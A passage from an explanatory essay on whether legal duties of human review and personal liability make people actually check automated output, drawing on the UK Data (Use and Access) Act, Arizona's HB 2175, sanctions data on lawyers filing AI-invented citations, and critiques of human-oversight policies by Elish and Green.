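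Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't specify how much a reviewer must read, but it lets ministers add detail through regulations. It also permits more automated decisions than before, with tighter limits for sensitive data, provided people can contest them and ask for human intervention.

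Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, comes closest to a duty to read. Before a health insurer denies a claim or a request for prior approval as medically unnecessary, a medical director must review the denial individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and can't rely solely on another source's recommendation. Signing denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did, would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. But the law sets no minimum time, so a doctor could open each file for five seconds and still leave a separate record for every denial.

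An insurer could offer better proof by measuring its doctors' catch rate with seeded errors, but none of these laws requires it to.

### Does personal liability make lawyers check?

A lawyer who signs a court filing is personally answerable for it. Under Rule 11 in US federal courts, the lawyer certifies by signing that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. They can also easily look up a cited case to see whether it exists. If personal liability reliably made lawyers check, citations invented by AI should be very rare.

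Lawyers have had a clear warning since June 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. The lawyers had cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented, and at first they stood by them. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, includes the case in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material.

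The database held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

Many of these cases don't involve lawyers. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 1,492 US entries in the database on 12 October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there were already 361 for 2026 at the time of the count. Only 116 of the 587 were marked as leading to a professional sanction.

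The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better AI tools, which invent fewer citations, so the decline isn't good evidence that lawyers have started checking.

Some of the decline may also disappear as he finds more cases. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of its cases date from before 2026, over 200 more than the estimate made at the end of 2025. Older decisions are evidently still being added, and the latest quarters have had the least time for late additions.

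Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so these counts can't give an error rate. The 361 entries for 2026 would be 3.6% of 10,000 such filings, or 0.036% of a million. The database also leaves out lawyers who found and deleted an invented case, and those whose invented case went unnoticed. The counts show that liability doesn't make every lawyer check, but not how many more would skip the check without it.

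A fairer test would compare filings from before and after a rule change. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Researchers could check every citation in a random sample of filings from each period. The rule might work by reminding lawyers at the right moment, but the foreclosure affidavits give reason to doubt this, because employees signed them swearing to personal knowledge they didn't have.

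The penalty may be too small or too unlikely to change what a busy lawyer does. Vaquill found a median penalty of $3,000 among US lawyer entries with a dollar figure. If a lawyer thinks an unchecked brief has a 2% chance of costing her $3,000, the expected penalty is $60, much less than the value of an hour of her time. Damage to her reputation or her client's case could be far worse, but it can deter her only if she thinks of it before she files.

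Even an explicit warning doesn't always work. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief didn't exist. After the court warned him, he filed another brief with an invented case. He had put his original brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The judge wrote that even on his own account he "would still have violated Rule 11 by submitting cases without reading them". His client lost by default, and the court later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

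Working conditions seem to matter as well as liability. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School analysed 114 cases, and the overwhelming majority involved lawyers from solo practices and small firms. These lawyers face the same rules as lawyers at large firms but usually have fewer colleagues to check their citations. But small practices are also common, and large firms may be better at correcting mistakes before a judge writes about them.

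### Does a duty to review just move the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, even if the operator barely controlled it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it. The shop's reviewer could end up in this position if her manager gives her 300 drafts an hour and then disciplines her over the kettle.

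In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. He argued that the policies therefore do harm by making faulty systems look safe and letting agencies and developers avoid responsibility. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it.

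There are still good reasons to keep a responsible person. Someone harmed by a decision needs a person who can hear their explanation and reverse the decision. A reviewer who catches few errors may catch some that no automatic check was designed to find, and the Utah judges rejected some warrants despite reviewing them quickly. If nobody has to answer for an approval, an organisation may have even less reason to make sure somebody reads the text.

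Much of the disagreement is about how much control the responsible person has. The lawyer in the trademark case chose his tools, had a warning from the judge and could have looked up every citation, so blaming him seems fair. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over authorities that AI had invented. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two but spared the local counsel, who had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

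A law could likewise hold the reviewer responsible for approving a draft that she had the time and information to check, and the shop responsible for the length of her queue.
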